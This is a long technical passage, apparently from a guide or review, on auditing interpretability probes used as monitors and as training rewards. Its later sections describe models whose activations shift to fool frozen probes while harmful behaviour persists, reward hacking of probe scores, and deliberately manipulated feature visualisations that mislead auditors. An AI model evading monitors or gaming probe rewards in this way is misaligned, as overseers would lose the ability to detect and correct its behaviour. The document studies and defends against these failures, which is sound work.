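A developer who starts with only one readout can train a second on the same labels, because several different probes usually fit limited data equally well, as Jayabahu's two probes did on the ally trials. Zhang and colleagues relate their filter to an older technique, query-by-committee, in which several models learn from the same data and people label the examples on which the models disagree.

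Developers can also encourage the disagreement during training. They fit two probes at once and minimise

L = L₁ + L₂ + λ × average of [ p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ]

L₁ and L₂ measure how badly each probe fits the labelled answers. The average is taken over unlabelled answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two probes' probabilities that an answer is correct. The expression in brackets is close to 1 when the probes confidently agree and close to 0 when they confidently disagree, and λ sets the weight of the average. If the labelled answers are all either correct and endorsed or wrong and rejected, one probe might learn to detect correctness and the other endorsement. People can then label the answers on which the probes disagree.

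This search can produce meaningless disagreements. With 4,096 activations per answer, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels on up to 4,097 answers. Given 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled answers, two probes could therefore fit every label and still disagree on every unlabelled answer, without either tracking a recognisable concept. The developer should use many more unlabelled answers than activations per answer, or compress the activations first. In either case, they should then check that both probes are still accurate on labelled answers kept out of training.

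### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer has two correctness probes for the same model. The *ordinary probe* was trained on a random sample of labelled answers, and the *mixed probe* was also trained on hand-built conflict cases. The probes disagree on 1,200 (6%) of 20,000 unlabelled answers. People check 100 answers chosen at random from each kind of disagreement.

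| Labels from the two probes | Answers in the pool | Checked | Found correct | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: correct. Mixed: wrong | 900 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Ordinary: wrong. Mixed: correct | 300 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Scaled up to all 1,200 disputed answers, the errors are

- **Ordinary probe:** 0.80 × 900 + 0.60 × 300 = 900
- **Mixed probe:** 0.20 × 900 + 0.40 × 300 = 300

with a margin of about ±80 on each.

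The ordinary probe therefore makes about 600 more errors than the mixed probe, which is 3% of the pool. The other 18,800 answers can't change this difference, because when the probes agree they are either both right or both wrong, but they do affect each probe's total error rate. If people check 300 of them and find the shared label wrong on 12, or 4%, then each probe makes about 750 errors on the 18,800. This brings the total error rates to about 8.3% for the ordinary probe and 5.3% for the mixed one.

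The developer next looks at what the errors have in common. Of the 80 wrong answers that the ordinary probe accepted, the model endorses 71 when asked. The model endorsed only 30 of 300 wrong answers in the opening section's table, so the ordinary probe seems to track endorsement and shouldn't be used to catch confident mistakes. Of the 40 wrong answers that the mixed probe accepted, 31 have the right number but the wrong unit, so this probe needs training examples with wrong units and then a test on new examples.

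### Inputs that people can't judge

An optimised input may make no sense to people, in which case their judgement is weak evidence of where the human concept ends. In the 2020 image study, the images usually looked like noise when both classifiers had been trained only to assign labels. Training one of them on a large set of non-digits as well didn't help.

Golan and colleagues count such images as evidence against both classifiers, since neither should have detected a digit. That is reasonable for a digit detector, but a developer who wants to know whether a probe tracks correctness learns little from its score on gibberish. The rating instructions can also hide the problem. In a pilot for the photograph experiment, some people rated every unnatural image zero for every category. The researchers then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category, and offered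 a bonus for spotting the difficult ones.

Constraining the search works better. Because Reznik and colleagues searched only among the outputs of an image generator, their 1,008 images all contained object-like shapes. A participant's choice matched the majority choice of the others 85–87% of the time. Participants had to choose between two categories, though, so they couldn't reject both.

Natural inputs can be harder to judge than synthetic ones. In the sentence study, at least nine out of ten people agreed on 60% of the synthetic pairs but only 37% of the selected natural pairs. The developer should offer a "can't tell" option for every input and report how often people use it.

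### Error rates on searched inputs

A search deliberately collects failures, so the error rate on its results does not measure how often the readout fails in use. Reznik and colleagues' experiment shows how much this selection can change the error rate. They tested four image classifiers designed to resist small, malicious changes to an image. Each one matched people's choices 49–51% of the time on images optimised to make it disagree with another classifier, compared with 65–72% on images aimed at other classifiers.

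The design also guaranteed the average of 50%, because each image had two classifiers giving opposite labels and people had to pick one of those labels, so every choice matched exactly one classifier. The experiment did show that none of the four stood out. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier that shared people's categories would have scored about 86%, lowering the others' scores. Another 17 classifiers that were not used in the search give a fairer measure of the general mismatch. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time.

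In their face study, Golan and colleagues therefore use accuracy on controversial faces to compare models, not to measure how good each model is in absolute terms. To estimate how often failures occur, a developer needs a random pool of inputs and a sample from both those on which the readouts agree and those on which they disagree, as in the worked example. Optimised and generated inputs show only that a failure exists, but that still matters if an attacker or a training run might find it.

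### When the search finds nothing

A search can't find an error that both readouts share, such as following endorsement, and using two different language models as the readouts may not prevent shared errors. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which sentences 18 models and human readers pick out. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two models from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. The newer models also agreed more with readers, but only up to the level at which readers agree with one another. If correctness judgements follow the same trend, two recent models will share more of their mistakes, and the search will miss them.

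The search can also fail because the optimiser gets stuck. Reznik and colleagues got 991 of the 1,008 images they needed from their first eight attempts per combination, and the other 17 from further attempts with new starting points.

The second readout can be inaccurate, as long as its errors differ from the first's. In the sentence study, the researchers used the table of two-word frequencies to find faults in GPT-2. They searched for changes to natural sentences that made them less likely under the table but no less likely under GPT-2. People preferred the altered sentence in only 22 of 100 pairs, so even this crude readout exposed many of GPT-2's mistakes. For a correctness probe, the second readout could be a calculator or a fact lookup, even if it covers only some of the answers.

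## Have people check the highest-scoring examples

People who read the answers can catch errors that both readouts share, which a search for disagreement can't find. They only have time to read a few hundred, so the developer should give them far more of the highest-scoring answers than a random sample would contain. This is because an optimiser pushes the model towards high scores, where the probe had few training examples. Ordinary test sets also contain few examples in that range, so the probe's test results reveal little about how it behaves there.

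### What a random sample misses

In this invented example, a correctness probe scores a million answers, of which 700,000 are correct and 300,000 are wrong. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring answers, 400 are wrong. The probe labels all the other answers correctly.

Its error rate over the whole million is 0.04%, and its AUROC is about 0.999. The probability that a random sample of 300 answers contains no errors is

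(1 − 0.0004)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.89

so the developer would miss the fault about 89% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing even one error, people would have to check about 7,500 answers. But 30 answers drawn at random from the top 1,000 should contain about 12 errors, and the chance that they contain none is less than one in a million.

If people check n randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3.

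The bound applies only to the population the developer sampled. After 300 clean checks from the full million, the error rate across the million is probably below 1%. But 1% of a million is 10,000, so all of the top 1,000 could still be wrong. After 300 clean checks from the top 1,000, the 1% bound applies only to those 1,000 answers. Neither result covers answers the model writes after more training. The rule also fails if people read down from the highest score, because the 30 highest-scoring answers aren't a random sample of the top 1,000.

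Raters also miss errors, and if they catch only a fraction s of them, the limit rises to 3/(sn). For example, if raters who catch half the errors check 300 examples and find none, the limit is 2%. Raters may miss the largest share of errors among the highest-scoring examples. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested people on pairs of faces that an algorithm had scored as similar. When the faces belonged to different people, reviewers were worse at noticing this the higher the algorithm's score, most clearly in the highest score band.

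A correctness probe could cause the same problem if the wrong answers it scores highest also look most plausible to a reader. Raters should therefore verify answers in the top band with a calculator or an original source, even if they judge the others only by reading them.

### Running the audit

1. Collect answers from several datasets, and record where each one came from.
2. Sort them by score and divide them into bands that get narrower towards the top, such as the highest 0.1%, the rest of the highest 1%, the rest of the highest 10%, and everything else.
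3. Draw a random sample from every band in every dataset.
4. Shuffle the samples and hide the scores, the bands and the model's own verdicts.
5. Give the raters the written definition of the intended concept. Ask for a label, with a "can't tell" option, and a sentence explaining it.
6. Report the precision of each band, meaning the share of the readout's positive labels that the raters confirm. For bands below the threshold, report how many positives the readout missed. Give the number of checks and an interval each time.

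Raters should work separately at first, even if they discuss their answers later. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) tests how edits to the evidence change decisions made under written rules. Three reviewers examined 400 randomly chosen pairs of original and edited cases without seeing the model's judgements or one another's answers. They judged what each edit had changed before they learned what it was supposed to change. The paper notes that this audit doesn't establish that every label in the dataset is right, because the reviewers took the original labels as correct.

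Marking an example "wrong" is enough to calculate precision, but the reason it is wrong can help reveal faults elsewhere in the data. *VERDICT* (2026) reports an audit of software that reads chemical structures from images in documents. A chemist checked 400 of the software's labels without knowing its confidence in each one. Precision was higher in the higher-confidence tier (99.5%) than in the lower one (95.8%). The audit also found strings of zeros and dots that didn't represent molecules but had passed the automatic filters. The researchers then searched all 6,320 labels for such strings and found 20, all in the lower tier.

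Sampling by band deliberately over-represents the rare bands, so an overall error rate has to weight each band by its true size. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this when it checks three language-model judges of AI agents' behaviour. For each judge, a person reviewed four transcripts the judge had labelled positive, three it had labelled negative and three borderline ones. Weighting corrects for the uneven sampling, but not for the small number of checks. Even if a judge had been right about all four positives, its error rate among positives could plausibly be as high as 53%.

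The invented example of a million answers also shows why each band needs its own interval. Suppose people check 30 answers from the top 1,000 and find 12 errors, then check 300 of the other 999,000 and find none. The weighted estimate is 400 errors in total, which happens to match the true number. The top band probably contains between 230 and 590 errors, but the rest could contain anywhere from none to about 10,000. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of edits to detection rules, similarly reports an interval for each of its groups, which range from 73 to 5,861 edits, because a single overall interval would suggest more precision than the sample supports.

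### When the top examples mislead

So far, the raters have had a fixed question to answer, such as whether 14 × 14 is 197. Researchers also read a short list of top examples and infer what the readout detects, but this is much less reliable.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described characters bringing out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Each list suggests a plausible concept for the neuron, and a researcher with only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt it.

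Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Two annotators examined each set.

| What the set contained | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction in the activations | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Across four datasets, the average neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns. More worryingly, the top examples for random directions looked just as meaningful, even though nobody trained those directions to detect anything.

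The paper traces the illusion to three causes. Each dataset covers a narrow slice of language, so the top examples from different datasets come from different regions of the model's activations. Similar sentences also have similar activations, so the top examples in almost any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 in 25 sets.

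BERT is far smaller than current models, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to them, but the checks still make sense. A correctness probe's highest-scoring maths answers might all be short sums, while its highest-scoring legal answers all quote a statute, and either pattern could come from the dataset instead of the probe. Using several datasets would show whether the pattern changes with the dataset. Mixing in sets of random answers would show how often the raters find meaningless patterns.

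A model's maker could also deliberately make the top examples misleading, for instance to pass an outside audit. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) altered an image network until unrelated pictures replaced a unit's top examples, while the network's accuracy fell by only 0.04%. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes an attack that can also change which examples rank highest, but a broader sample from the top of the distribution often recovers the original concept. This is a good reason to sample from the whole top band instead of showing people only the first nine examples.

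Feature visualisations, which are images optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible, are even easier to manipulate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) added a circuit of six units to an image classifier. One unit detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation, and the circuit's output responds to feathers in the first case and doughnuts in the second. An auditor who relied on the visualisation would conclude that the output detects doughnuts. When the researchers manipulated the visualisations of the whole last layer, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

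They found a related problem in a network that nobody had tampered with. Throughout the first two-thirds of its layers, the activations for a visualisation of, say, a cat differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of other things did.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a function's highest and lowest points reveal very little about the rest of it. Even for many restricted kinds of function, knowing these points doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction of whether the value at a new input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The researchers recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming what a unit does. Similarly, an audit of only the top band could find perfect precision there while the middle bands are full of errors.

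### Coffee and coffins

A misleading description can arise without any manipulation. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied the output of sparse autoencoders in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given token. Researchers call each number a feature and hope it corresponds to one human concept. There are far too many features for people to inspect, so another language model usually reads some texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it.

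In Llama 3.1 8B, one feature had the description "references to coffee" but activated on the token "coff", including the one in "coffin". To check this, Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The ordinary model continued with "coffin", while the altered one used terms such as "casket" instead.

This probably happened because coffee is much more common than coffins in ordinary text, so the texts used to write the description were mostly about coffee. If they had been funeral notices, the description of the same feature might have been "references to coffins".

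A feature in another layer was much closer to the human concept. It activated on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and it activated more strongly on test sentences that were more closely related to coffee. People could not have told from its description, "mentions of coffee and related terms", that it matched the concept better than the other feature did.

The researchers found similar faults elsewhere:

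- A feature for "Morocco" also activated on "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature for exposure to hazards also activated on the exposure setting of a camera.
- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", ignored the word "coffee" on its own but activated on "cup of poison".
- Some features had by far their highest activation on the marker that opens every text. A ranking of individual tokens would put that marker first for every document, so the developer should remove such markers before dividing the scores into bands.

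Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common they are.

### Measuring what else activates a feature

A coffee feature that also responds to coffins detects coffee, but not only coffee. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures these two properties separately, along with two other aspects of the match between a feature and its description, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

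- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts that fit the description. Clarity is high if these texts activate the feature more strongly than random natural texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** a language model rates natural texts, taken from both the highest and the lower activation bands, for whether they contain the concept. Responsiveness is high if texts with the concept activate the feature more strongly than texts without it.
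- **Purity:** this uses the same ratings, but it is high only if the strongest activations all come from texts with the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** the researchers amplify or reverse the feature while the model writes. Faithfulness is high if this makes the concept appear more often in the output.

Clarity and responsiveness are both calculated as |2 × AUROC − 1|. Purity is the average precision. It is calculated by going down the list of texts from the highest activation and, at each text that contains the concept, noting what share of the texts so far contain it. Purity is the average of those shares.

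A feature can have high responsiveness but low purity. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 texts mention coffee, 10 mention coffins and 980 mention neither. A feature gives the coffin texts the highest scores, then the coffee texts, then everything else. Each coffee text outranks 980 of the 990 texts without coffee, so the AUROC is 0.99 and the responsiveness is 0.98. But the coffee texts rank 11th to 20th, so the purity is only 0.33. Anyone who read the ten highest-scoring texts would see that they all mention coffins instead of coffee.

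Descriptions fail in different ways. One feature responded to "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high, but its clarity was low because texts written from that description didn't reliably activate the feature. Another feature responded to "each" and many unrelated words, which lowered its purity.

Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 random features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2. The descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. The researchers' own descriptions scored higher, at 0.57, 0.78 and 0.69.

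They also tested an older measure, which scores a description by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activations. In a set of Llama neurons, the 10% that scored best on this measure had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the full set, and lower purity. A developer who used this score to select neurons for a monitor would have gained little and made false alarms more likely.

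FADE's ratings come from a language model, GPT-4o mini, so they can't replace a human audit. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, but on only 45% of those it rated as partly expressing it. FADE leaves out the partial cases when calculating responsiveness and purity. A human audit should keep them, because they show where the readout's boundary differs from the intended one.

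### Gaps that high-scoring examples don't show

Reading the highest-scoring examples can reveal false positives, but a missed positive has a low score, so it never appears among them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which every example looked fine and the problem was what was missing. They built an interface for checking features and had three experts use it on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B.

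One feature activated on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another activated on "state". Each looked sound alone, and its written description matched its examples. But when an expert compared the examples side by side, the first feature appeared to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". A monitor that relied on this feature would miss "state", and the feature's high-scoring examples would not show the gap.

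The 16,384 features form about 134 million possible pairs, so the interface shows only pairs whose features point in similar directions. For a correctness probe, the developer can compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers on the same subject and look for correct answers that scored low.

The interface also affected the experts' judgements. One expert read the machine-written explanations before the examples, and reversed three labels after finding patterns that weren't obvious at first. The two who studied the examples first didn't have this problem. Three people are too few to measure such an effect, but it is easy to hide the explanation until a rater has written down a first impression.

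Each expert spent about two hours labelling 138 to 168 items by hand, and a classifier then extended those labels to the remaining features. To check the results, one of the researchers labelled 233 of the features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison uses macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results, with a maximum of 1. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

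The 233 features were unusually hard, and the reference labels reflect one person's reading of the categories, so these figures are a rough guide at best. They still suggest that a developer shouldn't use a classifier to extend a few dozen human labels to thousands of cases without checking the result. However, people were much better than automatic rules at catching one kind of fault, features that responded to a jumble of unrelated texts. The rules identified only 10% of these, compared with 67–87% in the experts' sessions. One expert suggested that the interface should also show a random sample of the features that the classifier had labelled with high confidence.

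## Keep some probes out of training

Once a developer trains a model on a probe's score, a good score from that probe is no longer independent evidence that the model has improved. Suppose a correctness probe has passed all the checks so far and becomes the reward. Its score can rise because the model gives fewer wrong answers, or because the wrong answers now produce activations that the probe scores as correct. To tell these two causes apart, the developer needs probes that were kept out of training.

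| Kind of probe | Fitted to | Role in training | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training probe | The original model's activations | Supplies the reward, the penalty or the choice of examples | Did training improve the score it aimed at? |
| Held-out probe | The original model's activations, on separate examples | None | Does a readout that training never used still work, and does it show the same improvement? |
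| Retrained probe | The trained model's activations | None | Can a probe still read the concept in the new model? |

None of the three shows whether the model behaves better. For that, people have to label its outputs.

A training probe can reach its target without measuring anything. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained a small language model together with readouts meant to keep 512 chosen words readable in its activations. The readouts reached a low training loss, but a freshly fitted probe could read nothing extra. The readouts had scored well by always predicting "absent", which is correct for most of the words in most texts.

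### The order of work

1. Split the labelled data by question, so that two answers to the same question never end up in different sets. One set is for fitting the training probes, one for the held-out probes, one for the retrained probes and one for testing them all.
2. Vary the held-out probes. They should read different layers, include at least one non-linear design, and learn from different material. The material can matter a great deal. Jayabahu cites a study of about 2,000 probes in which the contrast between system prompts used for fitting accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The token position matters too. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes from before post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant) still worked at the positions of the text itself, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer.
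3. Measure how much the probes' errors overlap, and replace any held-out probe that makes nearly the same errors as a training probe.
4. Seal the held-out probes. Store their weights, their thresholds and the result that will count as a pass, and don't consult them while choosing settings.
5. Train the model. If possible, also train a control version on the same data for the same number of steps, without the probe signal.
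6. Have people label a sample of the trained model's outputs, then test all three kinds of probe against those labels.

For step 3, let *a* and *b* be the error rates of two probes and *c* the share of answers on which both are wrong. The correlation between their errors is

φ = (c − ab) / √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

If two probes are each wrong on 10% of answers and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of answers and φ is 0. If both are wrong on 8%, φ is 0.07 / 0.09, or about 0.78, and the second probe adds little to the first. The developer should also calculate φ on conflict cases, because ordinary data may contain too few errors to show the overlap.

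Developers can easily undo sealing by accident. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on a held-out probe has used that probe as a training signal, even though no version was trained on it. If all 20 versions are equally good, the winner will still score nearly two standard errors above the average by luck.

The control version is there because probes also get worse when nobody trains against them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, though the paper warns that this doesn't cleanly separate information that moved from information that disappeared. Without a control,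 a developer might mistake this drift for evasion.

### Reading the three results together

Suppose the labels show that the trained model still gives wrong answers, but the training probe scores them as correct. If the held-out probes catch these answers, training has probably made only the training probe unreliable. If the held-out probes miss them but a retrained probe catches them, the activations have changed but still contain information about whether the answers are correct.

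A retrained probe's failure is harder to interpret. The layer may no longer contain the information, or may contain it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Dingeto reports a case where the information seems to have been lost. Training a model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions lowered the accuracy of newly fitted probes too, although the model predicted text as well as before. A retrained probe can also fail because it has too few examples to learn from, which can happen when the model now gives very few wrong answers.

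A new probe's success also needs checking, because the probe may have learned the task from its training examples rather than read something the model already represents. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes the usual control, which is to shuffle the labels or replace the activations with random ones, refit the probe, and test it on the real data. The refitted probe should do no better than chance.

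### A small test with toxic comments

Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared all three kinds of probe in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate classifier built on the language model RoBERTa labelled each response as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 responses, using the average activations at layer 20.

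They trained the model in two ways. In preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each comment, a probe picked the least and the most toxic, and training made the least toxic response more likely relative to the most toxic one. For comparison, they also used RoBERTa instead of a probe to pick the responses. In the other method, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments but penalized it whenever a probe detected toxicity in its activations. This simulates the situation of a developer who wants a model to learn the information in an unfiltered dataset without the tone.

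| Training | Source of the signal | Toxicity rate | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | RoBERTa | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference | 1 probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference | 10 probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation | No penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation | 1 probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
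| Imitation | 10 probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The untrained model's toxicity rate was 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.22 in the second.

Surprisingly, preference training with probes left toxicity easier to read than preference training with RoBERTa did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model which has to distinguish the responses a probe prefers from those it doesn't will keep the features the probe reads. But the probes scored the original model's activations, before training began, so the model couldn't improve its scores by changing its own activations. That is a simpler explanation for why the training probes survived, but it doesn't explain why training with RoBERTa, which didn't use the activations of the model being trained either, made toxicity so much harder to read.

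The damage may be noise, since Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so 0.14 and 0.11 differ by three responses. In a separate set of runs in their appendix, imitation without a penalty gave 0.40 instead of 0.38, and the ten-probe version gave 0.37 instead of 0.35. Both shifted by 0.02, while the whole benefit of the penalty was 0.03.

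The AUROCs get noisier as training succeeds, because fewer toxic responses remain. With 11 toxic responses out of 100, an AUROC of 0.87 would have a standard error of about 0.07. The shortage may also have made the retrained probes worse, since at a toxicity rate of 0.11, a set of 500 responses contains about 55 toxic ones to learn from, compared with about 115 before training. This could partly explain the otherwise odd result that the retrained probes did worse than the old ones after training with RoBERTa.

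Wehner and Fritz conclude that an ensemble of probes is largely unnecessary if the developer can retrain afterwards. That is reasonable for a developer who only wants a working monitor, since retrained probes scored at least 0.92 in every run that used probes. But a held-out probe is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether the training worked. It can score thousands of new outputs immediately, without the new labels that retraining needs, and help people find the ones worth reading.

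The held-out probes in this experiment were not very independent, either. Wehner and Fritz cite the low cosine similarity between the probes' weights, 0.25 on average, as evidence that they are unlikely to fail together. But all of them had the same design, layer and source of labels, and different weights can still produce almost the same scores. Suppose two probes share one component that accounts for a quarter of each one's squared length, and have nothing else in common. Their cosine similarity is 0.25. If the activations vary eight times as much along the shared component as along the others, and independently of them, the correlation between the two probes' scores is

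(0.25 × 64) / (0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 1) ≈ 0.96

This is why step 3 compares errors instead of weights.

### Frozen probes and updated ones

In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reported a much larger test, in which probes supplied the only signal for changing the models' behaviour. The researchers tried to make two models less harmful, a Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed and a Mistral 7B without a moderation mechanism. They also tried to make Qwen3-14B more honest.

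At each step the model wrote responses, and the probe gave every token a score z, positive for harmful and negative for benign. Training then reduced

loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × (drift from the original model on ordinary requests)

The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. Training adjusted the weights to lower this loss directly, so it could change the model's activations as well as its text.

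With a frozen probe, the first term fell to zero but the behaviour remained. A language model graded the responses to 100 harmful requests for how much usable help they gave, and the average stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. The activations for harmful and benign text both shifted in the same direction, until the harmful ones crossed the threshold. The two groups were still separable, so AUROC would have shown little sign of the problem. In step 6, the developer should therefore also report the share of bad outputs caught at the original threshold.

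The researchers then kept training the probes after every step, using the same labelled examples but the model's current activations. This time harmfulness fell substantially, while general ability stayed close to its original level. Replacing the probes with new ones at each step gave similar results. On questions that pressure a model to contradict its stated beliefs, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

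Finally, they fitted new linear probes to the finished models. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model tested | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against an updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| After training against a frozen linear probe | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |

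The concepts stayed readable, but on Llama the retrained probe scored 0.90 whether the training had worked or failed. A good score from a retrained probe is therefore evidence that monitoring is still possible, but not that the behaviour improved.

The main test also used responses from an existing dataset, which the trained models read but did not write. It therefore shows that a model still distinguishes harmful text from benign text, but not that a probe would catch harmful responses the trained model might write. The dishonesty figures also depend heavily on the material. On the pressure questions used to measure honesty, a new probe reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 afterwards.

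### Is a recipe a harmless answer?

One of the harmful requests was for a bomb-making tutorial. The original Llama refused, and the version without refusals complied. After training against updated probes, that version explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish, and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

Whether this counts as success depends on what the developer meant by harmless. The recipe passes if the intended concept is "the response gives no usable help with causing harm", but fails if it is "the model recognises a harmful request and handles it as a responsible person would", because the model answers as if the request were about dinner. The user can't tell from the reply that the system has declined, and someone reviewing the logs may not notice that there was a harmful request.

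The recipe was one of the better outcomes. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses, and broken text made up a large share, especially on Mistral. When asked for a way to post fake reviews, one model produced an empty numbered list that ran past 60. Another response called manipulating someone into suicide "challenging but rewarding" before it listed warning signs and ways to offer support. That response contains no instructions for causing harm, but few people would call it harmless. Under the grading scheme, it counted as a turn towards benign content.

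Much of this comes from the labels used to train the probes. Annotators marked each response in the dataset as safe or unsafe, so the probes learned what an unsafe response is like. The researchers acknowledge that such an objective doesn't specify what a good response is. An empty list can satisfy it as well as a polite refusal.

Another reply in which the probe-trained Llama turned a bomb into a dish casts some doubt on the new probes. A freshly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", which the paper presents as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. But nothing in the recipe is dangerous, so the probe may equally be detecting, in part, the rival concept of dangerous words. Conflict cases, such as harmless texts about bath bombs and dangerous instructions that avoid the obvious vocabulary, would settle the question.

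### Reading the reward from a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad et al.) tries to prevent evasion by running its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model therefore can't raise its score by changing its own activations.

This prevents the failure seen with frozen probes in the September study, where the activations changed without a change in behaviour. The model can still earn reward by finding text that the probes overrate, which is also a selection fault. Prasad and colleagues guard against the crudest versions of this by multiplying the probe's score by two others, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so the reward is zero if either of them is zero.

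They also looked for signs that the model had found a shortcut to a high score. It made about as many checkable claims per response after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it was not avoiding errors by claiming less. When they used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 repairs, the success rate was about the same whether the probes ran on activations from the original model or the trained one. This comparison used only one seed, but it suggests that the reward probes remained usable on the trained model, at least after 360 steps.

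Freezing the copy doesn't fix a readout fault or a boundary fault. If the probes track what the copy represents as correct, and the copy represents 197 as the correct answer to 14 × 14, then a correction to 196 may earn a low reward. Improving the trained model's arithmetic won't solve this, because the copy stays frozen.

### Should interpretability be the test set?

Many people in AI safety object to any training on a model's internals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called it "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. They object because training against a detector rewards both better behaviour and behaviour that is harder to detect. A developer who trains only on outputs can still inspect the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still inspect the activations. A developer who trains on the activations too has nothing further to inspect, so if the warnings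 stop, nobody can tell whether the behaviour improved or became harder to detect. Research has shown that models can learn to evade probes under some kinds of training.

Critics also worry that AI companies could learn too late that a method has ruined the last reliable detector, because companies tend to adopt a technique that works unless someone has already shown that it causes harm.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a taboo on the research is a mistake. He argues that all training optimises some proxy, and that whether internals make a worse proxy than outputs is an empirical question. Interpretability also has many tools, so a model that evades linear probes might still be readable in other ways. Training usually finds the easiest solution, so a probe doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as learning the good behaviour is easier than evading the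 probe. He adds that interpretability hasn't yet been shown to work as a test set, since he doesn't trust any current lie detector.

Nanda does worry about repeatedly updating the probe during training. He expects this to push the model towards representations that are harder for any probe to read, whereas after training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably just fit a new one. The September study supports his view of frozen probes, but its evidence on updated probes is mostly against him, because the concepts stayed readable. One hint in his favour is that some of the later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted entirely new probes at every step. The harmfulness runs lasted only 50 steps, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of training.

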